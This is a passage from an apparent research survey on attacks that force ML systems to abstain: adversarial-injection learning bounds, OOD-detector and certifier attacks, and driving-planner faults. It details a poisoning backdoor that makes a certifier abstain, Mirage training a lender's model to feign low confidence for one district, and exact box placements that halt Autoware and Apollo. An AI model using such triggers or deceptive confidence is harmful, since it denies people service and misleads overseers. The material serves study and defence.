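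Balcan and colleagues bound how often their classifier abstains on natural data, but not how often it abstains under attack. Their attacker can make it abstain every time, because moving an input's representation far enough in any direction takes it beyond the threshold distance from every training example. The classifier can't err on such an input because it doesn't answer.

### Unfamiliar inputs mixed into a stream

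*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that arrive one at a time, as they do for a car, which cannot wait for a batch of 100,000 before deciding which to reject. In each of T rounds, an adversary either lets an ordinary input through or injects one of their own. The learner answers or abstains, and sees the right answer either way, but it never finds out which inputs the adversary injected.

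Goel and colleagues score a learner by counting its mistakes on all inputs but its abstentions only on ordinary ones. Abstaining on injected inputs adds nothing to the score, so the score need not grow in proportion to the number an adversary injects. They justify this with the example of a self-driving car that meets unknown road signs and hands control to its driver. That is a fair argument about integrity, but it leaves out the disruption caused by the handover, and the score would be the same if the car had no driver and had to stop.

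Goel and colleagues gave a learner whose expected total score grows only as d² log T, provided that it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved on this in November 2026. Their learner tracks how much the remaining hypotheses can still disagree about ordinary inputs. For each new input, it works out how much disagreement would remain after each of the two possible answers. If more than three quarters would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more, so a mistake always removes at least a quarter. The measure starts at no more than (1 + T)^d and cannot fall below 1, which gives

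mistakes ≤ d × log(1 + T) / log(4/3)

Over a million rounds with d = 10, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on an average of at most two ordinary inputs in total.

These numbers are very small, but they don't cover forced halts. This learner updates its list of hypotheses only after a mistake, not after an abstention, so an input that halts it once will halt it every time the attacker repeats it, until a mistake on some other input changes the list.

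The guarantees are weaker if the learner does not know what ordinary inputs look like. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first learner that works for every set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension. Its guarantee assumes that the attacker fixes all the injected inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible trade-off under the same assumption. A learner can keep mistakes to the order of T^α and abstentions on ordinary inputs to the order of d × T^(1 − α), for any α from 0 up to 1, and no learner can do better on both. When the two are balanced, their total grows as √(dT).

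An attacker who reacts to the system is harder to handle. Blanchard and colleagues cover this case only for some sets of hypotheses, and their limits contain large extra terms. For linear classifiers with ten input features, these terms come to far more than a million in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, so the limit guarantees nothing.

In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) had already proved that the total must grow at least as √T, even when d is 1. Their construction would divide a million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary traffic, and the adversary injects the rest. The learner cannot tell the blocks apart. An abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in the ordinary block, and the chance that a guess is wrong is of the same order. Either way, each round adds about a thousandth of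 an error to the learner's expected total.

The same construction shows that the score has little to do with availability. A learner that abstained in all million rounds, and so never answered anything, would score 1,000, which is within a constant factor of the best possible result.

Leaving abstentions unpenalized is reasonable in some applications. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that speeds up a program by guessing which instructions it will need next. When the processor abstains, it waits until the next instructions are known, as it would without guessing. An attacker who forces abstentions removes the speed-up but does no other harm. A designer can rely on these theorems when abstaining does so little harm.

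### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

In other theorems, every abstention does count, whoever caused it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that may ask a human mentor what to do at any step. Every action except asking carries some chance of irreparable harm. The agent should end up nearly as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks should shrink towards zero.

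In the worst case, an agent whose requests for help become rare is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, so that knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that seldom asks never asks about most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a tiny risk, but over a long run the risks add up to near-certainty. The proof involves no attacker, since the inputs arrive at random.

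The agent can provably succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a set that a standard learner could learn, and if an action that is safe for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm most of the time. It also acts as an OOD detector, asking for help if the new input is too far from every input for which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take.

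Over T steps, with inputs described by n numbers, the expected number of requests is at most of the order of

T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)) × (a term that grows with log T + diameter^n)

The diameter is the largest distance between any two inputs the agent has met. The first factor alone allows about 100,000 requests in a million steps when n = 1, and about 720,000 when n = 10. The share of steps with a request eventually shrinks to zero, but with many dimensions the guarantee permits requests at almost every step for a very long time.

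An attacker can raise the upper limit by supplying inputs that are further apart. In ten dimensions, doubling the diameter multiplies the last term by 1,024. This doesn't prove that an attacker could force that many requests, but the theorem no longer rules it out.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents whose actions change the situations they meet later. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. Their agent treats similar situations alike, so it still asks for help less and less often. However, the situations it meets follow fixed probabilistic rules, whereas a human attacker can watch the agent and change tactics.

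Both papers also assume a mentor who answers immediately, however many requests arrive. The ten reviewers could not do that.

### When unfamiliar inputs run out

Together, these results suggest that a system can be forced to halt only a finite number of times if someone supplies the right answer after each halt, the set of hypotheses is limited, and the whole system retains what any part of it has learned. Any of these conditions can fail in a real system.

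A KWIK learner that isn't given the right answer cannot remove any hypothesis from its list, so the same input halts it every time. A person can clear a halted case without teaching the system anything. For example, remote staff can tell a car to drive round an odd object without changing how its software treats the next one. ConfGuard's monitor also learns nothing from the estimates it rejects. Blanchard and colleagues describe a learner that gets no answer after it abstains, but their guarantee covers only mistakes and abstentions on ordinary inputs.

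Late answers also let an attacker force more halts. If engineers update a model once a week, an attacker who shows it the same input every ten minutes can force 1,008 halts before the update. That is more than the 999 an adversary could force with 1,000 different inputs if the model learned from each answer immediately.

The answers must also be reliable. Li and colleagues describe a learner estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. It would need to halt only once if it could see the true probability, but when it sees only individual tosses, their formula allows 738 halts before the estimate is within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A wrong answer is worse, because it can leave the learner certain of a false hypothesis. This can happen if a reviewer says "no" to the one input among the 1,000 whose correct answer is "yes", since the learner then rules out the true hypothesis.

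Answers also don't help when a halt comes from a cautious rule, such as stopping for traffic cones, because the thousandth cone triggers the rule just as the first did.

Even a finite set of hypotheses that is simple by the usual measures can let an adversary force halts for longer than any attack would last. Suppose again that each hypothesis labels a single input "yes", but an input is now a string of 30 binary digits. The VC dimension is still 1, yet an adversary can force more than a billion halts. At six a minute, that would take about 340 years. With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be no limit to the number of halts. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn under KWIK-like conditions.

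Designers can reduce how often a learner can be made to say "I don't know" by allowing fewer hypotheses. This improves availability but puts integrity at some risk, because the smaller set may leave out the true hypothesis. If all the remaining hypotheses agree on a wrong answer, the learner gives that answer instead of abstaining.

The KWIK limit applies to a single learner. If 300 machines each learned separately, an attacker could use the same 999 inputs on every one and force 299,700 halts. If the machines shared a memory that updated instantly, the fleet's total would be 999. But all 300 would halt if they received the same new input before the first answer came back, which could happen if an attacker altered a map or data feed that the whole fleet uses.

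Sharing also spreads errors. An attacker who gets a reviewer to give one wrong answer could remove the true hypothesis from every machine's list at once. Operators could require a second reviewer to confirm each answer before the fleet learns from it, but then every halt would take twice as much reviewer time.

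## Experiments on image classifiers that may decline to answer

The theorems assume that an adversary can find inputs on which a learner abstains. Experiments on image classifiers test how easily attackers can find or make such inputs, though they usually give the attacker more access than a real one would have. Most of the researchers set out to study wrong answers, and their measures often leave out abstentions.

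### How a detector scores a picture

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each category, called a logit. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that category. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_C into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The simplest OOD score is the largest of these probabilities, known as the softmax confidence. The energy score depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them:

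energy score = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

For both scores, higher means more familiar. Three invented pictures show how they differ.

| Picture | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 1 | 98% | 6.0 |
| B | 2, 1, 1 | 58% | 2.6 |
| C | 2, −2, −3 | 98% | 2.0 |

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so it is the same for A and C. The energy score is lowest for C because there is little evidence for any category.

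Other detectors use an earlier layer, where the network represents the picture as a list of numbers called features. They measure how far these features are from those of the nearest training pictures, or from the average for each category. The second method can use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little.

In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) describe the final step: the detector accepts picture x if its score S(x) ≥ τ, a fixed threshold, and otherwise raises an alarm. To set τ, engineers typically score ordinary pictures held out of training and choose a value that 95% of them reach. With 10,000 pictures, τ is roughly the 500th lowest score. The 5% allowance for false alarms is a convention. In their 2023 experiments, Chen and colleagues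 allowed 1% for handwritten digits and 5% for colour photographs, which are harder to classify.

### Unfamiliar pictures that need no alteration

An attacker who submits an unfamiliar picture to make a classifier abstain succeeds whenever the detector flags it. *Better the Devil you Know*, by Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, measured how often this happens with classifiers trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. ODIN, a detector based on softmax confidence, flagged more than 78% of the pictures from every unfamiliar collection tested. Another detector flagged 83.5% of pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and 88.3% from a smaller one. Both detectors used the usual 95% setting.

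The paper presents these figures as evidence of good detection, but they are also success rates for an attacker who wants the system to halt, and the attack requires only a folder of photographs. With one of the weaker scores that Stoica and colleagues tested, the classifier would have rejected an average of 46% of unfamiliar pictures at the usual threshold, ranging from 38% for photographs much like the training pictures to 57% for photographs of places.

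*Better the Devil you Know* mostly studies outlier attacks, which make an unfamiliar picture pass as familiar. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its range, the detector ODIN failed to flag 97.4% of altered ImageNet pictures as unfamiliar. These attacks make a classifier abstain less often, so their success rates don't measure how often an attacker can force it to abstain.

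### Pushing a familiar picture past the threshold

Sometimes the attacker can alter a picture but not replace it, for example because it shows a road sign that other people's cars must read. The attacker then tries to find a perturbation δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes the score S(x + δ) as low as possible.

Even a small limit on the change to each pixel value can be enough for an attack, because a picture contains so many values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the top logit is 4 above the runner-up, which gives a confidence of about 98% if the other categories are negligible, and that this gap changes by an average of 0.25 for each unit of change in a pixel value. Changing one value by 1/255 shifts the gap by about 0.001. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount in the harmful direction cuts the gap by about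 3, and confidence falls to 73%. With a threshold of 80%, the detector rejects the picture, even though the classifier's answer hasn't changed and a person would see no difference.

Real networks respond less evenly than this, so Chen and colleagues' 2020 inlier attack works in small steps. It starts from a random disturbance within the limit and, after each step, trims any change that exceeds the limit. For detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, the attacker follows the detector's output instead of the classifier's confidence.

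An attack with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 1/255 raised one detector's false positive rate by 95.52% on CIFAR-10. In this field, a false positive is an unfamiliar picture that the detector accepts, not a familiar one that it rejects. The tests altered both kinds of picture, so the figure doesn't measure how many familiar ones the detector would have rejected at a fixed threshold.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) provides clearer evidence that confidence is easy to lower. Its attack reduces the classifier's confidence when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. If a disturbance would change the answer, the attack halves the disturbance and tries again, up to 15 times. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

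When the attack had full access to an ImageNet classifier and a disturbance limit of 0.005 (slightly more than 1/255), almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that such attacks can use smaller disturbances than ordinary attacks, because they don't have to push the picture over the boundary between two categories. Their method requires the true label, or a good guess at it, to determine whether to raise or lower confidence in each answer. An attacker who only wants the classifier to decline to answer doesn't need the label and can lower confidence in every answer.

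### Measures that leave out false alarms

These experiments rarely report how many familiar pictures an attack would push past a fixed threshold. One common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Another measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar pictures a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

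Neither AUROC nor FPR95 uses the threshold that the operator set before the attack. Suppose an attack lowers the scores of all familiar pictures below that threshold, but unfamiliar pictures still score lower. AUROC remains 100% and FPR95 remains 0%, because a lower threshold would still separate the two groups. But the deployed system still uses the old threshold, so it would reject every picture.

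Galil and El-Yaniv also didn't measure whether an attack causes more abstentions, because they held the share of inputs answered at 77.8% before and after the attack. They tested SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain on some inputs. Its error rate on the inputs it answered rose from 0.67% to as much as 8.29%. If they had kept the original threshold for abstaining, some of that harm might have appeared as extra abstentions instead.

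In a third group of experiments, researchers attacked the classifier and then tested whether a detector could identify the altered pictures. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors that engineers can add to a classifier after training. They altered pictures to make the classifier err, with changes limited to 8/255 for CIFAR pictures and 4/255 for ImageNet. On one ImageNet classifier, a standard multi-step attack succeeded 99.97% of the time. The next table shows how often a clean picture scored as more familiar than an altered one.

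| Score used by the detector | Clean picture scored higher |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.08% |
| Energy | 0.12% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% |

The first two detectors nearly always scored the altered pictures as more familiar than clean ones. An ordinary attack makes a classifier confident in a wrong answer, so it tends to prevent a halt. An attacker who wants to cause halts with these detectors has to aim directly for low confidence.

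The Mahalanobis detector, by contrast, scored 99.95%, which implies that a threshold accepting 95% of clean pictures would reject about 99% or more of the altered ones. Rejecting them protects integrity, since the classifier would have been wrong about nearly all of them, but it also lets anyone who can run the standard attack halt the system almost every time. The result was less clear for other attacks. Against a simpler one-step attack, the detector scored 52.93%, little better than guessing.

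### Detectors built to resist both kinds of attack

In 2020, Chen and colleagues proposed training on altered pictures of both kinds. This improved AUROC under attack by up to 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and kept almost the same accuracy on clean pictures.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a later defence that also trains on altered pictures. It reports that an attack with a limit of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 reduced AUROC by only 6.72% but doubled FPR95. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose, so it can stay high while performance at the usual setting gets much worse. The paper also reports that AUROC fell further when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar pictures than when the attacker altered only one group.

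Stoica and colleagues found that some earlier detectors resist attacks in one direction but remain vulnerable to attacks in the other. ODIN and PRO, two similar detectors with this weakness, adjust each picture before scoring it. ODIN's adjustment raises the classifier's confidence, while PRO's lowers it.

Their own detector, ROSS, can use any existing score and needs no retraining. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and scores them all. It then takes the median score M and the typical distance D of the scores from that median. The idea is that noise hardly changes the score of a familiar picture, while the score of an unfamiliar one jumps around. The final score is

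min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) × (1 + λ / D)

Here λ is a constant, and T is the median score that 95% of familiar pictures reach. The second term adds a bonus for stable scores, but only for pictures with a median above T. Without this threshold, the bonus would make some very unfamiliar pictures look familiar, because their scores are low but stable.

Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS beats earlier detectors by up to 40 points of AUROC under attack and performs well against attacks in both directions. But the formula suggests that the bonus does little to prevent forced halts. If an operator sets the alarm threshold at T, the usual 95% setting, the final score reaches T exactly when M does, so the bonus changes no decisions and all the protection comes from taking the median of the noisy copies. Adding more noise makes the detector harder to attack but less accurate on clean pictures. Scoring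 25 copies, as in one of the paper's examples, also means running the classifier 25 times.

### Putting a price on rejecting altered pictures

The usual robustness measures don't count it as a failure when an attacker forces a classifier to abstain, so classifiers that abstain score better on them. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* proves that, under its definitions, widening the range of inputs on which a two-category classifier abstains always reduces its error under attack and increases its error on ordinary inputs.

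In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues objected that a rejected road sign may require a human to intervene, even if someone has altered it. They defined a measure called total robust loss. For each test picture, the attacker chooses the most damaging alteration within the limit ε. A wrong answer costs 1, and rejecting a picture with an alteration of size r costs ℓ(r). The measure is the average cost over all pictures. They considered two forms of ℓ:

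- ℓ(r) = 1 if r is at most α₀ε, and 0 otherwise
- ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

The first form applies the full penalty for rejecting an input altered by up to a chosen fraction α₀ of the limit, and no penalty for larger alterations. In the second, the penalty falls steadily to zero at the limit, and falls faster when t is larger.

The next table uses the first form. When α₀ is zero, this form penalizes only the rejection of unaltered images, as the older measures do. The limit on perturbation size was 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs.

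| Test pictures and method | α₀ = 0 | α₀ = 0.05 | α₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| Digits, CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

CCAT is the earlier method that rejected barely altered digits. Its loss on digits rises from 0.168 to 0.926 once the loss penalizes rejecting digits changed by up to 0.015. CPR, the new method, starts with a classifier trained on altered pictures. It searches for a small change that would flip the classifier's answer, and rejects the picture if it finds one. The search takes 20 steps for digits and 10 for photographs, and each step runs the network forwards and backwards, so CPR is much slower than an ordinary classifier.

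Attackers can still halt CPR despite its low loss. Chen and colleagues also tested it with every rejection within the limit counted as a failure. On digits, the strongest attack left CPR reliably correct on only 12.3% of pictures, compared with 96.1% when only wrong answers and rejections of clean pictures counted as failures. The attacker could therefore force a halt, but not an error, on about 84% of digits. For a version of CPR based on another training method, the figure was about 95%.

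The limit of 0.3 allows changes that anyone would notice, which partly explains these high rates. On CIFAR-10, where the limit was about a tenth as large, the same subtraction gives 13%. Errors were the bigger problem there, because the attacker could cause them on roughly 40% of pictures.

### A planted trigger that makes a certifier abstain

The experiments so far left training alone, but Tobias Lorenz and colleagues tampered with it to plant their certifier backdoor.

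Their certifiers calculate a range for each logit that covers every change to the image up to a given size. A certifier certifies an answer only if the chosen category's range lies entirely above every other category's range. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so the certifier sometimes fails to certify an answer that no such change could alter.

The trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the top left corner. In the direct attack, the attacker simultaneously trains the model to answer accurately, to give provable answers on ordinary pictures, and to produce overlapping logit ranges on pictures with the square. The attacker then sells or gives the model to the victim.

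In the poisoning attack, the victim trains the model, and the attacker can only add pictures to the training data. The added pictures amounted to 1% of the original data. Each had the white square and a random label, so the model could not learn a consistent answer for pictures with the square. For these pictures, the model's logits end up close together and the logits' ranges overlap.

The first tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The next table shows the share of answers that the certifier could prove safe against changes of up to 0.02 in each pixel. "Provable training" means training the model specifically to make proofs succeed.

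| Training and attack | Ordinary digits | Digits with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Provable training, no attack | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Direct attack | 97.1% | 14.6% |
| Provable training, poisoned data | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Ordinary training, poisoned data | 86.6% | 15.6% |

With provable training, the square raised the abstention rate from about 3% to 85% in the direct attack and 66% in the poisoning attack. Average accuracy on ordinary digits was 98.8% without an attack, 98.6% after the direct attack and 98.8% after poisoning, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor.

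Many of these halts prevented errors, because the square also caused misclassifications. Accuracy on marked digits averaged 46.9% after the direct attack. Lorenz and colleagues therefore trained another version that also had to classify marked digits correctly. It got 98.6% of them right, but the certifier could prove only 7.8% of its answers safe against changes of up to 0.03, and none against changes of up to 0.05. A system that relied on this certifier would withhold almost every answer, although nearly all were correct.

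For larger alterations, poisoning a model trained with provable training seems to have damaged integrity instead of availability. At a size of 0.05, the certifier still proved 93.6% of answers on marked digits, but average accuracy on those digits across the five sizes tested was only 8.8%, about what random guessing would achieve with ten digits. A proved answer can be wrong because the proof guarantees only that small changes to the input cannot alter it.

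Lorenz and colleagues repeated the poisoning attack on photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. With provable training and alterations of up to 0.01, the certifier proved 73.5% of answers for ordinary signs and 32.2% for signs with the square. The attack therefore works on more than digits, but even without it, the certifier failed on more than a quarter of ordinary signs, which is far too many for a car that stops or asks for help each time. Larger networks did worse. For one of them, the certifier could prove no answers for alterations of this size, with or without an attack.

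An attacker may need even fewer poisoned pictures. In tests on digits with ordinary training, adding 0.5% poisoned pictures reduced the share of proved answers on marked digits from 88.3% to 8.9%. With 1%, the share was 3.5%, but the main results give 15.6% for what seems to be the same set-up, so the size of the effect may vary between training runs.

The researchers also tried three existing defences against backdoors. Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, in case they serve the backdoor. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the share of proved answers on marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% on ordinary digits. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small mark that sends every picture to the same category, found nothing. A third method, which searches for unusually strong responses linked to one category, also failed. Both methods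 are designed to detect backdoors that produce a particular wrong answer, so they miss one that makes the model uncertain about every category.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because a trigger can send almost every case to it. They also call for guaranteed limits on how often anyone can force a system to abstain. Learning theorists have proved such limits, but for much simpler learners than these networks.

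### When the owner wants the system to abstain

The owner of a system may also want it to abstain on certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2025) studies how a dishonest institution could deny people a service and blame the model's uncertainty. Their attack, Mirage, trains a model to report low confidence for chosen kinds of input (Rabanser, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025).

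Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts repayment for 95% of applicants from one district. The lender retrains it to report only 60% confidence for these applicants, and sends every case with confidence below 80% to slow manual review. The applicants wait weeks, and the lender can say that its software flagged their cases as a precaution.

The proposed check relies on calibration, meaning that a model's reported confidence should match how often it is right. An auditor runs the model on a reference dataset with known answers. If 95% of its answers at 60% confidence are correct, someone has probably lowered the confidence artificially.

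The lender could still cheat by giving the auditor made-up confidence scores. To prevent this, Confidential Guardian has the lender prove that each score came from the model it actually uses. The lender does this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data behind it, so the model's parameters stay secret. Rabanser and colleagues report that the combination effectively prevents this misuse of abstention.

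If the reference data include nobody from the targeted district, the auditor has nothing to compare, and even a few people may not be enough. Suppose 1,000 cases have a reported confidence of 60%, and only 100 of them come from the district. If 95 of those and 540 of the other 900 are correct, overall accuracy is 63.5%, which is close to the reported 60%. The auditor would have to check the district separately to find the problem, and so would need to suspect it already.

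The check also offers little protection against outsiders. An attacker who alters live inputs leaves the reference data unchanged, and a planted trigger has no effect on reference pictures that don't contain it.

### From altered pixels to remote services and printed signs

Most of the attacks in these experiments used the classifier's parameters and changed pixel values directly. Few attackers can do both. Someone attacking an online service can usually change the pixels but can't see the parameters, and an attacker in the street can do neither.

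Galil and El-Yaniv tested an attacker without access to the target's parameters, who computed disturbances on ten substitute classifiers and checked only the target's answers. They measured the damage as the error rate among answered pictures, averaged across all confidence cutoffs. The attack worked much better when the target had the same design as the substitutes. With disturbances limited to 0.005, the error rate rose from 7.0% to 43.7% for a target with the same design, and from 6.9% to 18.5% for one with a different design. In similar tests, several classifiers working together resisted the attack better than one.

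Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial model from the AI company Clarifai that sorted pictures into "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content. They started with 30 harmless images, including handwritten digits and random noise, all of which the model rated safe. They then altered the images using only the confidence scores the service returned. All 30 attacks succeeded, after about 3,000 queries on average.

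Although the model gave wrong answers here rather than abstaining, Sehwag and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack because a flood of such pictures would make human moderators spend their time on harmless content. The test did not involve any moderators. At 3,000 queries per picture, an attacker who wanted six new pictures a minute would have to send 18,000 queries a minute, which a service could easily notice. The attacker could avoid notice by preparing the pictures slowly in advance or by uploading the same ones from many accounts.

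False alarms can overwhelm reviewers even without an attacker. Sehwag and colleagues cite reports that London's Metropolitan Police tried using software to find nudity in photographs, and that it kept flagging pictures of deserts, a common screen wallpaper.

Physical attacks can also work. Sehwag and colleagues printed custom signs and logos that a traffic-sign classifier would mistake for real signs. They randomly varied the lighting, angle and size during design so that the effect would survive being photographed. The custom signs produced the intended wrong answer 95.2% of the time. A printed pattern can therefore control a classifier's output through a camera, but the researchers were trying to cause confident errors, and nobody tested whether similar patterns could cause false alarms.

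A disturbance of 1/255 would probably be lost when printed and photographed, because changes in lighting and noise in the camera are often larger. The white square in the backdoor experiments is easier to print, but it was always the same size and in the same corner of the picture. A sticker on a real sign would change size and position in the camera's view as a car approached.

On the other hand, an attacker in the street doesn't need a computer or subtle changes. Researchers keep the changes small so that a person would still give the same answer, but a vandal can cover half a stop sign with a poster, and the classifier's confidence might well fall. Whether the car stops would then depend on the rest of its software, which processes many successive frames of the sign and may also have a map showing where the sign should be.

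## Simulator and laboratory tests on driving software and robots

A driverless car's planner is the software that chooses between actions such as driving on, changing lanes and braking. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues carried out the first systematic search for ways to make a planner stop the car needlessly. Their program, PlanFuzz, adds ordinary objects to simulated street scenes and looks for arrangements that stop the car even though the road ahead is clear.

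### How PlanFuzz finds needless stops

The attacker in this study can't touch the car's software or sensors. They can only add common, seemingly harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road, pedestrians on the pavement, or cars driving normally. Putting a box directly in front of the car doesn't count, because any car should stop for that. By this standard, the man who set cones around Waymo's taxis in Denver didn't exploit a fault in their planner.

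To let PlanFuzz detect needless stops, Wan and colleagues wrote a "planning invariant" for each driving situation, which lists conditions on the surrounding objects and states what the car should do if they all hold. When a car is following a single lane, for example, the conditions are that every static object lies wholly outside the lane, other vehicles are following behind or using the opposite lane, and pedestrians are off the road and not heading towards it. If the planner stops the car under these conditions, PlanFuzz records a fault.

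To find scenes that make the planner stop, PlanFuzz adds random objects, moves any that break the conditions to a permitted place, and runs the planner. It then varies and recombines the arrangements that came closest to causing a stop, and repeats the process.

It is hard to measure from outside how close the planner is to stopping the car, because it either stops the car or doesn't. PlanFuzz therefore tracks the numbers that the planner compares internally. Suppose the planner stops the car when it calculates a gap of less than 2.11 metres. An arrangement that narrows the gap from 2.7 to 2.3 metres doesn't stop the car, but the search keeps it because the gap is now closer to the threshold.

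Wan and colleagues tested three planners from two open-source driving systems: versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo and one version of Autoware. They recorded 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of situation and used individual moments from them as starting scenes. They give the number of scenes as 11,912 in their introduction but 28,789 in their description of the experiments.

In a further test, the researchers started from scenes they knew could lead to a fault. PlanFuzz found the faults again in an average of 46 seconds, compared with 208 seconds for a version without the internal measurements. A general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours. Anyone with a planner's source code could therefore run such a search quickly. Without the code, an attacker would have to experiment with objects in the street.

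### Nine faults and what triggers them

The search found nine faults.

| Planner | What the car is doing | What the attacker adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car following closely behind | Never changes lane |
| Apollo | Passing a stationary vehicle | An object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
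| Apollo | Passing a stationary vehicle | Boxes off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing a junction with traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing a junction with traffic lights | A pedestrian walking away | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Crossing a junction with stop signs | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
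| Autoware | Following a lane | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Cars in the neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |

Eight of the nine faults can keep the car from reaching its destination. Wan and colleagues count seven of these as permanent stops, including the case of the pedestrian walking away, though they list a permanent stop there only as a possibility. The ninth fault makes the car brake sharply.

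The fault at stop signs shows how an attacker can get round a recovery rule. When Apollo reaches a junction with stop signs on every side, it lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first and waits for them to leave. It includes any bicycle within 5 metres of a lane, so a bicycle parked beside the road stays on the list. Apollo has a time limit on this wait, but the limit applies only when the list contains a single vehicle or bicycle, so two parked bicycles hold the car indefinitely.

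Another rule stops Apollo from overtaking a queue of traffic. If a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, the car may pass it in the opposite lane unless something in front of that vehicle suggests that it is waiting in a queue. An attacker can make the vehicle appear to be queuing by placing one box in front of it.

Some of these stops are arguably justified. A pedestrian standing beside a crossing may be about to step out, and many careful drivers would stop. Stopping for a parked bicycle is much more clearly needless.

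None of these faults requires an unfamiliar object. During the search, PlanFuzz gave the planner the correct type, size and position of everything in the scene, so the car stopped for a bicycle it had correctly identified. A cautious rule caused the stop, as it did with the traffic cones in San Francisco.

Apollo has one rule that unfamiliar objects could trigger, which is to treat unknown moving objects as pedestrians. Wan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could steer several small wheeled robots, which the car can't identify, so that one always triggers the rule for pedestrians near a crossing. The car might then never move. They didn't include this attack in their simulated case studies.

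### How two boxes can close an empty lane

Apollo 5.0 keeps 0.4 metres away from static objects at the side of its path. The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide. If a box stands just outside each edge of such a lane, the planner calculates the usable width as

2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 metres

The planner assumes that the car is 2.11 metres wide, so it treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car stops and doesn't start again.

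By the same calculation, the attacker needs two boxes, because a single box leaves 2.3 metres, which is enough for the car. The boxes can be up to 5 metres apart along the road. If both are more than about 10 centimetres outside the lane's edges, the car has enough room to pass. In any lane wider than 2.91 metres, boxes outside the edges can't block the car.

Autoware is easier to stop because it keeps a clearance of 1.2 metres on each side. Wan and colleagues calculate that two boxes can block a lane up to 4.35 metres wide, a range that includes ordinary local and highway lanes. In a 2.7-metre lane, each box can stand more than 80 centimetres outside the edge, where few people would connect it with the stationary car.

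The researchers tested this in a simulator running all of Autoware's software, including object detection. The car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there roughly 30 minutes later. They then checked the code and confirmed that the car would never move again.

They also drove a real car along a 3.5-metre lane they marked out in a car park, with a cardboard box and a rubbish bin as obstacles. Autoware detected both objects in the recorded sensor data and decided to stop in every frame. A person drove the car throughout for safety. The test shows that real sensor data can trigger the rule, but the software never had to stop a real car or get it moving again.

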